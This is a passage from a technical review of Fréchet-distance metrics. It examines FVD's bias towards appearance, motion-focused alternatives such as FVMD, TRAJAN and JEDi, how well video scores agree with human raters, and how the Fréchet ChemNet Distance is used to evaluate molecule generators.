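| DIGAN, Sky Time-lapse | VideoMAE-v2 | 175 | 408 | 363 |
| TATS, Sky Time-lapse | I3D | 126 | 280 | 126 |
| TATS, Sky Time-lapse | VideoMAE-v2 | 213 | 376 | 353 |
| DIGAN, UCF-101 | I3D | 562 | 1,303 | 716 |
| DIGAN, UCF-101 | VideoMAE-v2 | 378 | 952 | 860 |

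With I3D, selected frozen videos had an FVD as low as or lower than the same model's moving videos in two of the ten combinations of model and dataset that the team tested. Both involved time-lapse skies, where one would expect this result because clouds drift slowly and I3D was not trained to classify them. Freezing the videos without selection raised FVD considerably in all ten combinations, so I3D is sensitive to missing movement, but better pictures can make up for it. Selection lowered the frozen videos' FVD by between 32% and 55% with I3D, but by only 5% to 13% with VideoMAE-v2.

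Training is a more likely explanation for the second result than embedding length. Longer embeddings are harder to match by selection, but the distance still fell by as much as 61% with the version of VideoMAE-v2 that had further training on Kinetics labels, whose embeddings are equally long.

Keeping the training checkpoint with the lowest FVD is a milder form of this kind of selection. The bias has also misled comparisons where no one deliberately selected videos. StyleGAN-V, another generator, makes 128-frame videos of skies with realistic motion. When Ge and colleagues replaced its motion component with an LSTM, the motion collapsed into a repeating pattern. FVD over all 128 frames improved from 191 to 173 with I3D, but worsened from 333 to 617 with VideoMAE-v2. Over the first 16 frames, I3D ranked the two versions correctly, with 120 for the original and 137 for the altered one, so it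 failed only on the longer clips, where a person can easily notice the repetition.

### Where in the distance the flicker lies

Lee and Kim used directional Fréchet distances to examine why the two encoders respond so differently. They rebuilt the steady and flickering distortions on 2,048 clips from UCF-101. They defined the appearance band as the directions that accounted for the most distance in the plan that moves the real clips onto the steadily distorted ones. They defined the flicker band in the same way, using the plan that moves the steadily distorted clips onto the flickering ones. They then measured how much of the distance between the real and flickering clips lay along each band.

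They computed the bands from four strengths of distortion and the distance from the fifth, to avoid testing directions on the data that produced them. The table gives shares of the total distance at the middle strength.

| Encoder and distortion | Top appearance direction | Top flicker direction | Top ten appearance directions | Top ten flicker directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, motion blur | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
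| I3D, elastic | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| VideoMAE-v2, motion blur | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| VideoMAE-v2, elastic | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

For the motion-blurred clips, a third of the I3D distance lay along a single appearance direction and only a fiftieth along the main flicker direction. Nearly half of the VideoMAE-v2 distance lay along the main flicker direction. FVD computed with I3D is therefore high for these clips mostly because their frames are blurred, and would be nearly as high without the flicker.

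The shares in a row can add up to more than one because a direction that reflects both blur and flicker counts towards both bands. Lee and Kim tested the effect of this overlap by removing it from one band and then from the other. For motion blur, the order of the shares stayed the same either way with both encoders. For elastic distortion with I3D, the order depended on which band kept the overlap. When the flicker band kept it, the appearance share fell to 0.34, below the flicker band's 0.50. This agrees with the earlier results, in which I3D responded much better to elastic flicker than to flickering blur.

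Directional shares distinguished the encoders at every blur strength, which is an advantage over comparing the FVDs of the two distorted sets. The share along the top flicker direction stayed below 0.06 with I3D and above 0.23 with VideoMAE-v2. The FVD comparison depends more on the strength chosen. As the blur gets stronger, the steady version's FVD grows faster than the amount flicker adds to it, so the ratio between the sets' FVDs with I3D shrinks from 1.41 at the mildest strength to 1.07 at the harshest. A test with strong blur could therefore make the bias look much worse than a test with mild blur would.

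Lee and Kim also tested a real generator, the text-to-video model ModelScope, using 2,048 clips prompted with the names of the UCF-101 classes. With the bands from motion blur, the top ten appearance directions accounted for 0.29 of the I3D distance and the top ten flicker directions for 0.15. With VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 0.095 and 0.096.

The flicker share fell from 0.15 with I3D to about 0.10 with VideoMAE-v2, and the appearance share fell further. Lee and Kim describe this as a shift towards the flicker band, but flicker gained only relative to appearance. Together, the two bands covered 38% of ModelScope's distance with I3D and 18% with VideoMAE-v2, so most of the difference between its videos and real ones lay outside the directions identified using blur and flickering blur. The experiment supports the view that VideoMAE-v2 gives relatively less weight to appearance, but it doesn't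 show that flicker dominates a real generator's score with either encoder.

### Encoders that follow points

A more direct way to measure motion is to discard appearance before computing the distance. *Fréchet Video Motion Distance* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) places a grid of 400 points on the first frame of a 16-frame clip and tracks them with a network called PIPs++. It then computes each point's velocity (the change in its position from one frame to the next) and acceleration (the change in its velocity).

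Suppose a point on a dancer's hand is at positions 10, 12, 14 and 16 in four consecutive frames. Its velocity is 2 and its acceleration is 0. If the hand jitters through 10, 14, 12 and 16 instead, its velocities are 4, −2 and 4, and its accelerations are −6 and 6. Real hands seldom reverse like that between frames, so large accelerations are a useful sign of bad motion.

To get an embedding of fixed length, the team divides each clip into 64 blocks, four along each side of the picture and four in time. In each block, they add up the log-scaled speeds in each of eight directions, then do the same for accelerations. This gives 1,024 numbers per clip. The Fréchet Video Motion Distance (FVMD) is the Fréchet distance between the embeddings of real and generated clips. The computation takes about 1.3 seconds per clip, over 90% of it spent on tracking.

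FVMD rose when Liu and colleagues applied the four sequence distortions from the original FVD study to videos of dancers. They did not run the test with equal damage per frame, but *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (Allen, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) did, using elastic distortion on UCF-101. Histograms like FVMD's were much less sensitive to flicker than the paper's own encoder, TRAJAN, so tracking points does not guarantee a good response to it.

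TRAJAN replaces the hand-designed histograms with a trained network. It compresses a video's point tracks into a table of 128 × 64 numbers, and a second network has to use that table to predict the paths of points that TRAJAN did not receive. The table therefore has to describe the motion of the whole scene. Allen and colleagues report that TRAJAN is more than three times as sensitive as the alternatives, which included I3D and two versions of VideoMAE-v2. Sensitivity is again the score of the flickering version relative to that of the steady one. This measure favours any encoder that ignores appearance, because a steady warp barely changes how points move, so the steady version scores low and the relative score is high.

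Allen and colleagues used a generator to continue 2,364 real clips and measured how far each result was from the true continuation. One result that looked right but moved in the wrong way ranked 38th closest with I3D and 74th with VideoMAE-v2, but 1,655th with TRAJAN.

Point tracks ignore appearance, so a video with the wrong colours, or with a distorted face that moves convincingly, can still score well. Physically impossible motion can also score well if it is smooth. In one generated video, a beer glass collapses into the table and disappears, yet the video scored highly on TRAJAN and every other metric the team tried, because the points on the glass moved smoothly and were easy to follow. PIPs++ could also hide such faults, since it estimates a plausible position when a point vanishes. Liu and colleagues list this as a benefit because it keeps the tracks complete.

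*Forecasting Motion in the Wild* (2026) applies FVMD to predicted point tracks, where FVD would make little sense because there are no images. The paper divides the clip into 16 × 16 × 8 blocks instead of 4 × 4 × 4, so its FVMD values aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

### A distance for talking mouths

Other researchers have built Fréchet distances for a single kind of movement. *Fréchet Oral Distance* (Myung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) evaluates programs that animate a face from recorded speech. Unlike the usual score, Lip Vertex Error, the Fréchet Oral Distance (FOD) doesn't require a 3D recording of a real speaker. Lip Vertex Error needs one because it compares points on the animated lips with their true positions. The FOD encoder, which processes about 1.5 seconds of video at a time, was trained on MRI films of people speaking and then on TIMIT-Vis, a set of computer-drawn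 animations of the vocal tract. The reference set is 100 TIMIT-Vis videos kept out of training.

The team compared four animation programs, each in one version trained on the face dataset VOCA and one trained on BIWI.

| Program | Lip Vertex Error, VOCA | FOD, VOCA | Lip Vertex Error, BIWI | FOD, BIWI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceFormer | 4.98 | 190.1 | 1.17 | 165.1 |
| CodeTalker | 4.79 | 187.4 | 1.12 | 167.9 |
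| SelfTalk | 4.25 | 181.5 | 0.96 | 163.9 |
| UniTalker | 3.86 | 176.9 | 0.81 | 162.1 |

FOD ranked the four programs in the same order as Lip Vertex Error on VOCA but swapped the two weakest on BIWI. A random ranking of four programs would match the whole order one time in 24, so the agreement on VOCA is encouraging but not strong evidence.

The size of the scores is more worrying than the exchanged pair. On BIWI, the best and worst programs differ by less than 6 points on a score of more than 160. The programs draw faces from the outside, while the reference videos show a simulated vocal tract, so much of every score probably comes from this difference. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder, though trained on moving mouths, responds to the mouth's static shape as well as its movement. They attribute the weaker result on BIWI to its side views, which partly hide the lips.

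## Do video scores agree with viewers?

I3D gives single frames more weight than movement. This is a fault in FVD only if viewers weigh them differently, so researchers have asked people to choose between generated videos and checked whether FVD gives the same ones better scores. Agreement ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance, and much of the variation comes from how they chose the videos.

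### The founding study

Unterthiner and colleagues trained four video predictors (CDNA, SV2P, SVP-FP and SAVP) on BAIR's robot-arm videos. Each model received two frames and generated the next 14. The team varied the settings and saved each model at several stages of training, which produced over 3,000 variants.

The study used two designs, each with groups of 10 model variants. In the "equal" design, the variants' scores on one metric matched to the first four or five digits and were close to the best quarter of all variants. This tested whether people could tell apart models that the metric scored almost the same. In the "spread" design, the variants were evenly spaced between the 10th and 90th percentiles of one metric, which tested whether people's rankings would match the metric's.

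The team took three videos from each variant. Raters watched two videos from different variants and chose the better-looking one, or said they could not tell. Two raters judged each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed. The table shows the percentage of the time each metric agreed with the raters. Kernel Video Distance (KVD) replaces the Fréchet distance with MMD but keeps the I3D logits.

| How the 10 variants were chosen | FVD | KVD | Frame-by-frame FID | SSIM | PSNR | Raters with each other |
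|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on SSIM | 74.9 | 70.4 | 71.2 | – | 21.4 | 77.8 |
| Equal on PSNR | 81.0 | 73.8 | 52.0 | 44.6 | – | 84.4 |
| Equal on KVD | 63.0 | – | 43.5 | 43.6 | 48.8 | 74.3 |
| Equal on FVD | – | 40.6 | 35.5 | 51.5 | 56.3 | 79.3 |
| Spread on FVD | 71.9 | 69.4 | 62.4 | 61.8 | 54.1 | 83.3 |
| Spread on KVD | 63.1 | 59.1 | 51.2 | 50.2 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| Spread on SSIM | 58.4 | 56.8 | 62.7 | 51.2 | 37.0 | 69.9 |
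| Spread on PSNR | 63.5 | 63.8 | 57.6 | 45.9 | 44.8 | 72.5 |

FVD agreed with the raters more often than any other score did in five of the seven groups where it could be compared. It was especially useful where the older scores failed. Among variants with equal PSNR, it agreed with the raters 81.0% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (84.4%).

The "spread on FVD" row is the best guide to everyday use, since developers usually compare models with different FVDs. There, FVD agreed with the raters 71.9% of the time. Even an ideal metric could not reach 100%, because the raters disagreed among themselves. They agreed with each other 83.3% of the time, so each would side with the majority about 91% of the time if all pairs were equally hard and nobody declared a tie. By that estimate, FVD was about halfway between guessing (50%) and the best possible result.

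KVD was slightly worse than FVD in five of the six groups that allow a comparison, and 0.3 points better in the other. Most of these differences are small for groups of 10 variants. The clearest evidence for FVD is that it often separated variants with equal KVD (63.0%), while KVD did poorly on variants with equal FVD (40.6%).

In Unterthiner and colleagues' study, raters agreed with each other on 79.3% of the pairs of variants with equal FVD. Unless they mostly agreed that the videos were indistinguishable, models with the same FVD can differ visibly in quality. The researchers emphasise instead that no other metric could reliably separate these variants.

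The test may have been unfair to some metrics. For SSIM and PSNR, the team generated 100 continuations of each clip and kept the best value, which may be a poor guide to a model's typical output. FVD also penalises a lack of variety, which a rater comparing two videos cannot see.

How the variants are chosen also affects a metric's agreement with viewers, which ranged from 58.4% to 81.0% for FVD. Liu and colleagues found the same effect in a later, similar study of VBench, a benchmark that scores individual videos on qualities such as smoothness of motion. The correlation between VBench's average score and people's ratings was 0.72 for videos chosen to cover a range of FVD scores, but 0.17 for videos chosen to cover a range of scores on a video version of FID. A single figure for agreement with viewers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the videos were chosen.

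### The 50-point threshold

Unterthiner and colleagues also asked how large a gap in FVD has to be before people notice it. They took models with an FVD of 200 or 400 and compared their videos with those of models that scored 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 points worse. They used five models at each score and three videos from each model, for a total of 1,800 comparisons.

When FVD scores differed by less than 50 points, their agreement with the raters was close to chance, but it rose quickly for larger differences. The team concluded that differences of 50 points or more typically correspond to visible differences in quality.

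Smaller gaps may still be meaningful. The 1,800 comparisons amount to about 110 for each combination of starting score and gap, so the standard error is roughly 5 percentage points, or more if videos from the same model resemble one another. The study could easily have missed a weak relationship at 20 points. The team also counted answers of "similar quality" as disagreement. If raters gave that answer for a fifth of the pairs, a perfect metric would agree with them only 80% of the time, and a coin flip 40%.

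The 50-point threshold for a meaningful improvement in FVD does not carry over to other settings.

On BAIR, the four model types had best FVDs between 116 and 316, so a 50-point difference is 16% to 43% of their scores. On the hardest of four datasets that the team made from the video game StarCraft 2, scores ranged from 699 to 2,031, so 50 points is only 2% to 7%.

**Other sample sizes.** The team computed FVD on BAIR from only 256 videos. With a larger sample, a smaller gap can be reliable.

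Because FVD is a squared distance, a 50-point gap is a larger change in the distance itself between better models, which have lower scores. Going from 200 to 250 raises the distance from 14.1 to 15.8, while going from 10 to 60 raises it from 3.2 to 7.7, nearly three times as much. Today's models also fail in different ways from those of 2018, so a given gap may correspond to a different visible fault.

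### JEDi

Luo and colleagues give the most detailed criticism of FVD. They argue that I3D embeddings are not Gaussian, that I3D responds poorly to distortions in time, and that FVD needs too many videos to give a stable value.

One of their tests illustrates the second complaint. They computed FVD between training videos and test videos, then blurred the test videos by an amount that varied from frame to frame. FVD was 64.7 without blur, 60.4 with slight blur, 65.6 with medium blur and 86.7 with strong blur. Slight blur therefore improved the score of real videos, since a lower FVD is supposed to mean more realistic video.

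Their replacement, the JEPA Embedding Distance (JEDi), changes both the encoder and the distance. The encoder is V-JEPA, which, like VideoMAE, learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. But it predicts an abstract description of the hidden parts instead of their pixels, so its training depends less on fine visual detail. Luo and colleagues used a version trained further on Something-Something-v2. They compare the embeddings using MMD with a polynomial kernel and multiply the result by 100. In the blur test, JEDi rose at every step, from 0.41 to 0.63, 1.14 and 1.63.

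#### How many videos JEDi needs

Luo and colleagues measured the distance between training and test sets at many sample sizes, up to 5,000 clips from each set. They considered the score stable once it stayed within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips.

| Dataset | Clips needed for FVD | Clips needed for JEDi |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 4,350 | 700 |
| Something-Something-v2 | 4,700 | 800 |

This is the basis for the paper's claim that JEDi needs only 16% as many samples. JEDi clearly settles sooner, but the FVD figures depend on where the test stopped. Suppose a score consisted entirely of sample-size bias and fell in proportion to $1/N$. It would come within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips when $N=5{,}000/1.05\approx4{,}760$. If the test had continued to 50,000 clips, the same score would have needed about 47,600. The FVD results are close to 4,760, so they mostly show that FVD was still falling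 when the test ended, not that 4,700 clips are enough.

#### The human study

Luo and colleagues report that JEDi improves alignment with human judgement by 34% on average. They measured this on distorted real videos, not generated ones. They took 24 clips each from UCF-101 and a collection of sky videos and applied four distortions: medium blur, strong blur, elastic distortion, and salt-and-pepper noise on 1% of the pixels. Twenty raters from an academic community compared the distorted versions in pairs.

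The team used these choices to calculate four numbers per dataset, each measuring how bad one distortion looked. They then computed the cosine similarity between these numbers and a metric's scores for the same distortions. The similarity is 100% when the two sets of numbers are proportional.

| Encoder | Distance | UCF-101 | Sky videos | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Fréchet (standard FVD) | 31.3% | 58.1% | 44.7% |
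| I3D | Polynomial MMD | 22.4% | 67.2% | 44.8% |
| VideoMAE-v2* | Fréchet | 55.7% | 79.1% | 67.4% |
| V-JEPA* | Fréchet | 74.6% | 86.3% | 80.5% |
| V-JEPA* | Polynomial MMD (JEDi) | 79.0% | 78.4% | 78.7% |

*With further training on Something-Something-v2.

The 34% is a gain of 34 percentage points, from 44.7 to 78.7, or a relative gain of 76%. All of it comes from the encoder. Replacing the Fréchet distance with MMD left the average almost unchanged with I3D and lowered it slightly with V-JEPA. Luo and colleagues also conclude that the encoder matters more than the distance. A developer could get most of this benefit by keeping the Fréchet distance and changing only the encoder, although MMD would still help with small samples.

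Cosine similarity is also a weak test here, because a metric that gives all four distortions the same score can still score high on it. The team inverted the raters' preferences to get badness scores. If they did this by taking reciprocals, the published choices imply that such a metric would reach about 72% on UCF-101 and 96% on the sky videos. Its average of 84% would be higher than JEDi's, even though it couldn't tell the distortions apart.

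The raters' raw choices are better evidence against I3D. On UCF-101, raters preferred the salt-and-pepper version to the strongly blurred one 95% of the time, yet salt-and-pepper noise raised I3D-based distances far more than the other distortions did. On the sky videos, raters agreed only 54% of the time, compared with 84% on UCF-101, so any metric had less of a shared judgement to match.

In a separate test on generated videos, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the generator Stable Video Diffusion on driving footage and scored its output at successive stages of training. They judged by eye that quality improved throughout. JEDi fell at every stage, giving a Spearman correlation of −1 with training time, while FVD's correlation was −0.6. The same MMD with VideoMAE-v2 features gave −0.9. These values are consistent with a test of five stages, where swapping one pair of neighbouring ranks changes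 −1 to −0.9.

### Generated videos of people and traffic

FVD agreed with viewers much better in a study of generated videos of people. In *What Are You Doing?*, Bugliarello, Arnab and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,544 real videos for testing models that animate a person from a starting image and a control signal, such as a moving skeleton. To check their metrics, they compared the outputs of seven models in all 21 pairs. Four researchers each made 25 choices per pair, or 2,100 in total.

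FVD's ranking of the seven models had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking, about what you would get by swapping one pair of neighbours. JEDi also reached 0.96, but FID reached only 0.22. FID gave good scores to the flickering videos from a model called MagicPose, while FVD gave them poor scores. FVD therefore detected flicker that mattered to viewers, despite I3D's bias towards single frames. Bugliarello and colleagues kept FVD as their quality score because it is faster to compute than JEDi.

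A random ranking of seven models would agree with viewers this well only about once in 700 tries, so the result is probably not due to chance. But the models differed in obvious ways, and some produced distorted colours as well as flicker. The benchmark also includes a real video for every generated one, which makes the reference set unusually suitable. FVD still missed some faults. Objects that people were handling sometimes disappeared, which hardly changed the score because they covered little of the frame.

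A study of driving videos is less favourable. In *MAD*, Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues (2026) adapted LTX, a general video generator, to driving scenes. (This MAD is unrelated to the audio score of the same name.) Their method first generates the movement of cars, pedestrians and lane lines as skeletons, then turns the skeletons into realistic video. For comparison, they also fine-tuned LTX on the same footage in the ordinary way. Raters who specialised in computer vision for autonomous driving compared five-second videos that started from the same frame.

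| Model size | Version | FID | FVD | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.66 | 67.17 | 16 |
| 2 billion parameters | MAD-LTX | 3.72 | 92.79 | 29 |
| 13 billion parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.94 | 69.56 | 15 |
| 13 billion parameters | MAD-LTX | 2.39 | 59.61 | 33 |

Raters preferred MAD-LTX at both model sizes. The ordinary version had the better FID at both sizes, while FVD was better for the ordinary version at the smaller size and for MAD-LTX at the larger. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the two scores "do not strictly correlate" with human preference in this field. They report FID and FVD in an appendix and rely on the human study for their main results.

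Two comparisons can show that FVD sometimes fails, but not how often. If the preferences are independent votes, the result that contradicts FVD is also the less certain of the two. A split of 29 to 16 or wider would occur about 7% of the time if raters had no real preference, compared with about 1% for 33 to 15. The 50-point threshold is also a poor guide for newer models. All four FVDs in the table are within 34 points of one another, yet raters had a fairly clear preference between the larger models.

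### Text-to-video models

Reference videos are hard to choose for models that generate video from a written prompt, because users can ask for scenes that nobody has filmed. *FETV* (2023), a benchmark of text-to-video models, took its reference videos from two collections of captioned clips, MSR-VTT and WebVid. It found that, in almost all categories of prompt, FVD matched human rankings of video quality better when it used UMT, a network trained on video and text, instead of I3D. *FETV* still treats human judgement as the standard where automatic scores fall short.

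Allen and colleagues collected ratings for videos from two existing benchmarks, EvalCrafter, with 11 text-to-video models, and VideoPhy, with eight. Three people rated each video on consistency, realism and interactions between objects. Because these videos have no real counterparts, the team used the same kinds of encoder to score each video individually instead of computing FVD. The I3D score was how confidently the network assigned the video to one action. The score from TRAJAN, the network that follows points, was how accurately it could reconstruct the points' paths, on the assumption that unnatural motion is harder to reconstruct.

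The I3D score barely predicted the ratings, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.14. TRAJAN's correlations were between 0.09 and 0.32. When the team averaged over the videos from each of EvalCrafter's 11 models, TRAJAN's correlation with realism rose to 0.9, while a score from VideoMAE reached only 0.07. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, so a metric can rank models well even if it predicts the ratings of single videos poorly.

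These results show that I3D's output is a poor guide to whether a single video looks realistic. They do not show that FVD would fail on the same models, because FVD measures the distance between two sets of embeddings rather than how confidently I3D recognises an action.

Human ratings of these videos have problems too. Ratings of the same video varied about half as much as one person's ratings did across the whole collection. In the ratings originally published with EvalCrafter, Allen and colleagues found that people mostly marked down videos with a lot of movement, however realistic the movement was. A metric could match such ratings by scoring videos with little movement as better.

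None of these studies compares FVD with viewers' ratings of the text-to-video systems that people use in late 2026. The evidence on FVD itself comes from older or more specialised models.

### What video papers report now

Researchers have long added human studies because of doubts about FVD. *Align your Latents* (2023), which introduced a high-resolution video generator, reports FVD but also includes a human evaluation because "FVD can be unreliable".

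FVD is still common in research papers, especially when there are real videos of the kind the model should produce. The survey *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) lists FVD and KVD among the standard metrics. *3MDiT* (2025), which introduces a model that generates sound and video together, reports FVD with I3D and a version of FAD. *FAIRT2V* (2026), on reducing gender bias in text-to-video models, reports FVD only where real reference videos exist.

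Many papers give people's judgements at least as much weight as FVD. *Populate-A-Scene* (2025), on placing people in scenes, reports both FVD and a human preference study. *Mitty* (2025), which turns videos of people doing a task into videos of robots doing it, also reports FVD. But its main measure is the share of videos in which three experts found no obvious artefacts or incorrect arm movements.

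In robotics, a video that looks good can still be useless for training or planning. *RoboWorM* (Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers test methods for speeding up video generators almost exclusively with scores of visual quality such as FVD. A faster model could score well even if the robot arm in its videos changes length from frame to frame. The paper therefore estimates the positions of the robot's joints and checks whether the distances between them stay fixed, which is possible because the robot's dimensions are known.

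Benchmarks of leading commercial models tend to score each video separately on several qualities. *VBench-2.0* (2025) does this and checks, for each quality, whether the models that win on its scores also win with people. *FIRM-Video* (2026) trains an automatic judge on about 90,000 annotations of videos from more than 20 generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. The annotations cover visual quality, how well the video follows the prompt, and whether its events make sense. Scores for visual quality cluster near the top, while scores for the other two vary widely.

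This helps explain the move away from FVD. If most videos already look good, a developer mainly needs to know whether they show what the user asked for. FVD cannot measure this, because its calculation does not use the prompts.

The replacements also need testing against viewers. *V2V-Bench* (2026), for models that edit existing videos, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with human preferences across its 11 measures. Its study used four source videos, ten edits of each and three annotators. *From Scores to Samples* (2026) evaluates a video generator with human votes and with a vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about images. On 20 pairs of videos, the vision-language model's preferences had a correlation of 0.60 with those of 42 human raters. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82.

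## Molecules: ChemNet and the checks that replace human judgement

Nobody can tell whether a new molecule would work as a drug just by looking at its structure. That depends on which proteins it binds to, how the body absorbs it and breaks it down, and whether chemists can make it. The Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) therefore has no equivalent of the viewing and listening tests used for video and audio, and the evidence for it comes from less direct checks.

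### From a string to 512 numbers

In SMILES, aspirin is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. Letters stand for atoms, with lower case for atoms in an aromatic ring. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. Preuer and colleagues turn such a string into an embedding as follows:

1. They write each character as a row of zeros with a single one, whose position identifies the character (one-hot coding). With an alphabet of 40 characters, aspirin would become a table of 21 rows and 40 columns.
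2. Two convolutional layers slide along the string and respond to short runs of characters. A run such as C(=O)O, for instance, indicates an acid or an ester.
3. A max-pooling layer shortens the sequence by keeping only the strongest response in each small stretch.
4. Two LSTM layers, one on top of the other, process what remains from start to finish.
5. The state of the second LSTM layer after the last step is the embedding.

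The LSTM layers are needed because neighbouring atoms in a molecule can be far apart in its string. The first and last ring atoms of aspirin are bonded, but the string has four other ring atoms between them. In larger molecules the gap can be dozens of characters, too long for a convolution that covers only a few.

During training, a final layer turned this state into predictions for about 6,000 assays, which are laboratory tests of whether a compound has a particular biological effect, such as blocking an enzyme. The assay results came from the databases ChEMBL, ZINC and PubChem. Because all these predictions use the same state, it should retain a wide range of chemical features. But training does little to make the state retain features that don't affect the assay results. For example, two molecules can be equally active even if one takes many more steps to make.

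Preuer and colleagues wanted the embedding to capture both chemistry and biology because neither alone is enough for drug design. A small structural change can abolish a molecule's activity but might barely alter a purely chemical description of it. Two very different molecules with the same effects would look the same in a purely biological description. They therefore chose a layer between the input and the output, and then tested whether the biological information made a difference.

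### Five skewed sets of real molecules

For this test, Preuer and colleagues imitated faulty generators by selecting 5,000 real molecules at a time with a deliberate bias. They scored each set with FCD and with the Fréchet Fingerprint Distance (FFD), which uses the same formula but replaces ChemNet's embedding with a purely chemical one, a 2,048-bit fingerprint of the molecule's substructures. They also computed four common measures:

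- druglikeness, which combines properties such as solubility and stability in the body;
- logP, which is higher for molecules that dissolve more readily in fat than in water;
- the synthetic accessibility (SA) score, an estimate of how hard a molecule is to make;
- internal diversity, the average dissimilarity between the fingerprints in a set.

| How the team chose the molecules | Common measures that clearly changed | FFD and FCD |
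|---|---|---|
| Druglikeness in the lowest 5% (below 0.19) | Druglikeness | Both rose |
| logP in the highest 5% (above 6.15) | logP, druglikeness | Both rose |
| SA score in the lowest 5% (below 1.91) | SA score | Both rose |
| One large cluster of similar molecules | Internal diversity | Both rose |
| Active against one protein, PLK1 | None | Both rose |

FCD thus responded to every bias, while each of the common measures missed at least two. This is good evidence that FCD can replace several separate checks as a general test for bias, though it doesn't identify which bias is present.

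Preuer and colleagues mislabel the third set as difficult to synthesise. The SA score runs from 1 for easy to 10 for hard, so they had picked the molecules that are easiest to make. The rise in FCD was correct, because the set was unusually simple compared with the reference. But the test doesn't show whether FCD would detect molecules that are too hard to make, which is a more serious fault in a generator. The test does show that a set can score worse for differing from the reference in a way that chemists would welcome.

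FCD separated the biased sets from ordinary molecules more distinctly than FFD did, especially the PLK1 set. Preuer and colleagues attribute this to the biological information in ChemNet. That is plausible, but FFD also uses longer vectors than FCD. If all dimensions had equal variance, the sample-size bias from 5,000 molecules would be about four times as large for FFD as for FCD, relative to the total variance. FFD would then be well above zero even for ordinary molecules, so the rise for a biased set would look smaller. A comparison with fingerprints reduced to 512 numbers, the same length as FCD's vectors, would have been fairer.

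The PLK1 result may also make ChemNet look better than it is. The 5,000 active molecules came from an assay in PubChem, one of the databases that supplied ChemNet's training data. The team used molecules that ChemNet had not been trained on, but if the same assay was among the 6,000 training assays, ChemNet had already been trained to predict activity against PLK1. A protein outside those assays would be a harder test.

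### Scores of published generators

Preuer and colleagues then scored molecules from published generators against 200,000 random real ones, drawing 10,000 molecules from each generator ten times.

| Source of the molecules | What it was built to do | FCD |
|---|---|---|
| Real molecules | – | 0.22 |
| LSTM trained on ChEMBL | Produce molecules like those in ChEMBL | 1.62 |
| Six models tuned by trial and reward | Produce molecules active on the dopamine receptor DRD2 | 24.14 to 47.85 |
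| Rule-based baseline | Serve as a trivial comparison | 58.76 |

The paper describes the baseline both as random strings of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, 1 to 50 atoms long, and as a model that produces only methane. These would be different tests, since a methane-only model has no variety. Either would be useless for drug design, so it is reassuring that the baseline ranked last.

The team checked these scores by noting that the ranking "matches our intuition". The general model came closest to general molecules. Two of the methods aimed at DRD2 moved further away as training continued, as one would expect when they specialised. These checks are sensible, but the differences are so large that a much cruder distance might have passed them too. They don't show whether FCD can rank two good generators, and no one judged the molecules independently.

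Even a model that produced only potent DRD2 drugs would score badly against this reference set, which is meant to represent all known molecules, so a score of 24 to 48 does not mean that the DRD2 models failed. Preuer and colleagues make this point and suggest changing the reference set to evaluate targeted models. Known active molecules would be the natural choice, although few proteins have the thousands needed for a stable covariance estimate.

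A table in *Molecular optimization using a conditional transformer for reaction-aware compound exploration* shows how little a general FCD reveals about a targeted generator. The paper introduces a generator called TRACER and compares it with others on several proteins. It reports each generator's FCD to its training data, along with the share of its molecules that a separate program predicts to be active. These are the figures for three generators on DRD2 and on the enzyme AKT1:

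| Generator | FCD, DRD2 | Predicted active, DRD2 | FCD, AKT1 | Predicted active, AKT1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule Chef | 2.60 | 0.90% | 3.13 | 0.47% |
| DoG-Gen | 2.97 | 23.9% | 3.14 | 28.0% |
| TRACER | 14.3 | 17.0% | 12.2 | 25.5% |

Choosing by FCD on AKT1 would select Molecule Chef, which has the smallest share of predicted actives of the three generators. DoG-Gen has almost the same FCD, but its share of predicted actives is about 60 times higher. TRACER has by far the worst FCD and nearly as many predicted actives as DoG-Gen.

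### Chemists and laboratories as judges

A program that predicts a molecule's activity is only a substitute for an experiment. The review *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* explains that generators are harder to evaluate than predictors because a predictor can be tested on molecules that someone has already measured, while a new design, by definition, has never been measured.

Experienced chemists can at least say which designs they would pursue. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, researchers at the drug company Novartis asked 35 of its medicinal chemists to choose between pairs of molecules. They turned the choices into a score for any molecule, using a method adapted from rating players in competitive games. The score captured information that standard calculated properties lacked, and it was better than a popular measure of druglikeness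 at distinguishing different kinds of molecule collection. The researchers deliberately kept the question vague, which they list as a main limitation. A chemist might prefer a molecule because it looks safe, easy to make or familiar, and the score mixes these reasons.

Chemists also disagree with each other. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* modelled the choices of individual chemists and found that seven of them decided largely by the arrangement of rings, but in different ways. Two had clearly contrasting preferences, and another liked fused aromatic rings except when they were attached to a non-aromatic ring. A panel's average can hide these differences, and chemists from one company may share habits that another company's chemists lack.

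Another approach, inspired by Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, is to check whether a generator's molecules can pass for ones proposed by people. *A Turing Test for Molecular Generators* (2020) describes three such tests and reports large differences in the results. These tests catch molecules that look absurd to an expert, but they don't measure usefulness, since a program that copied existing molecules would pass.

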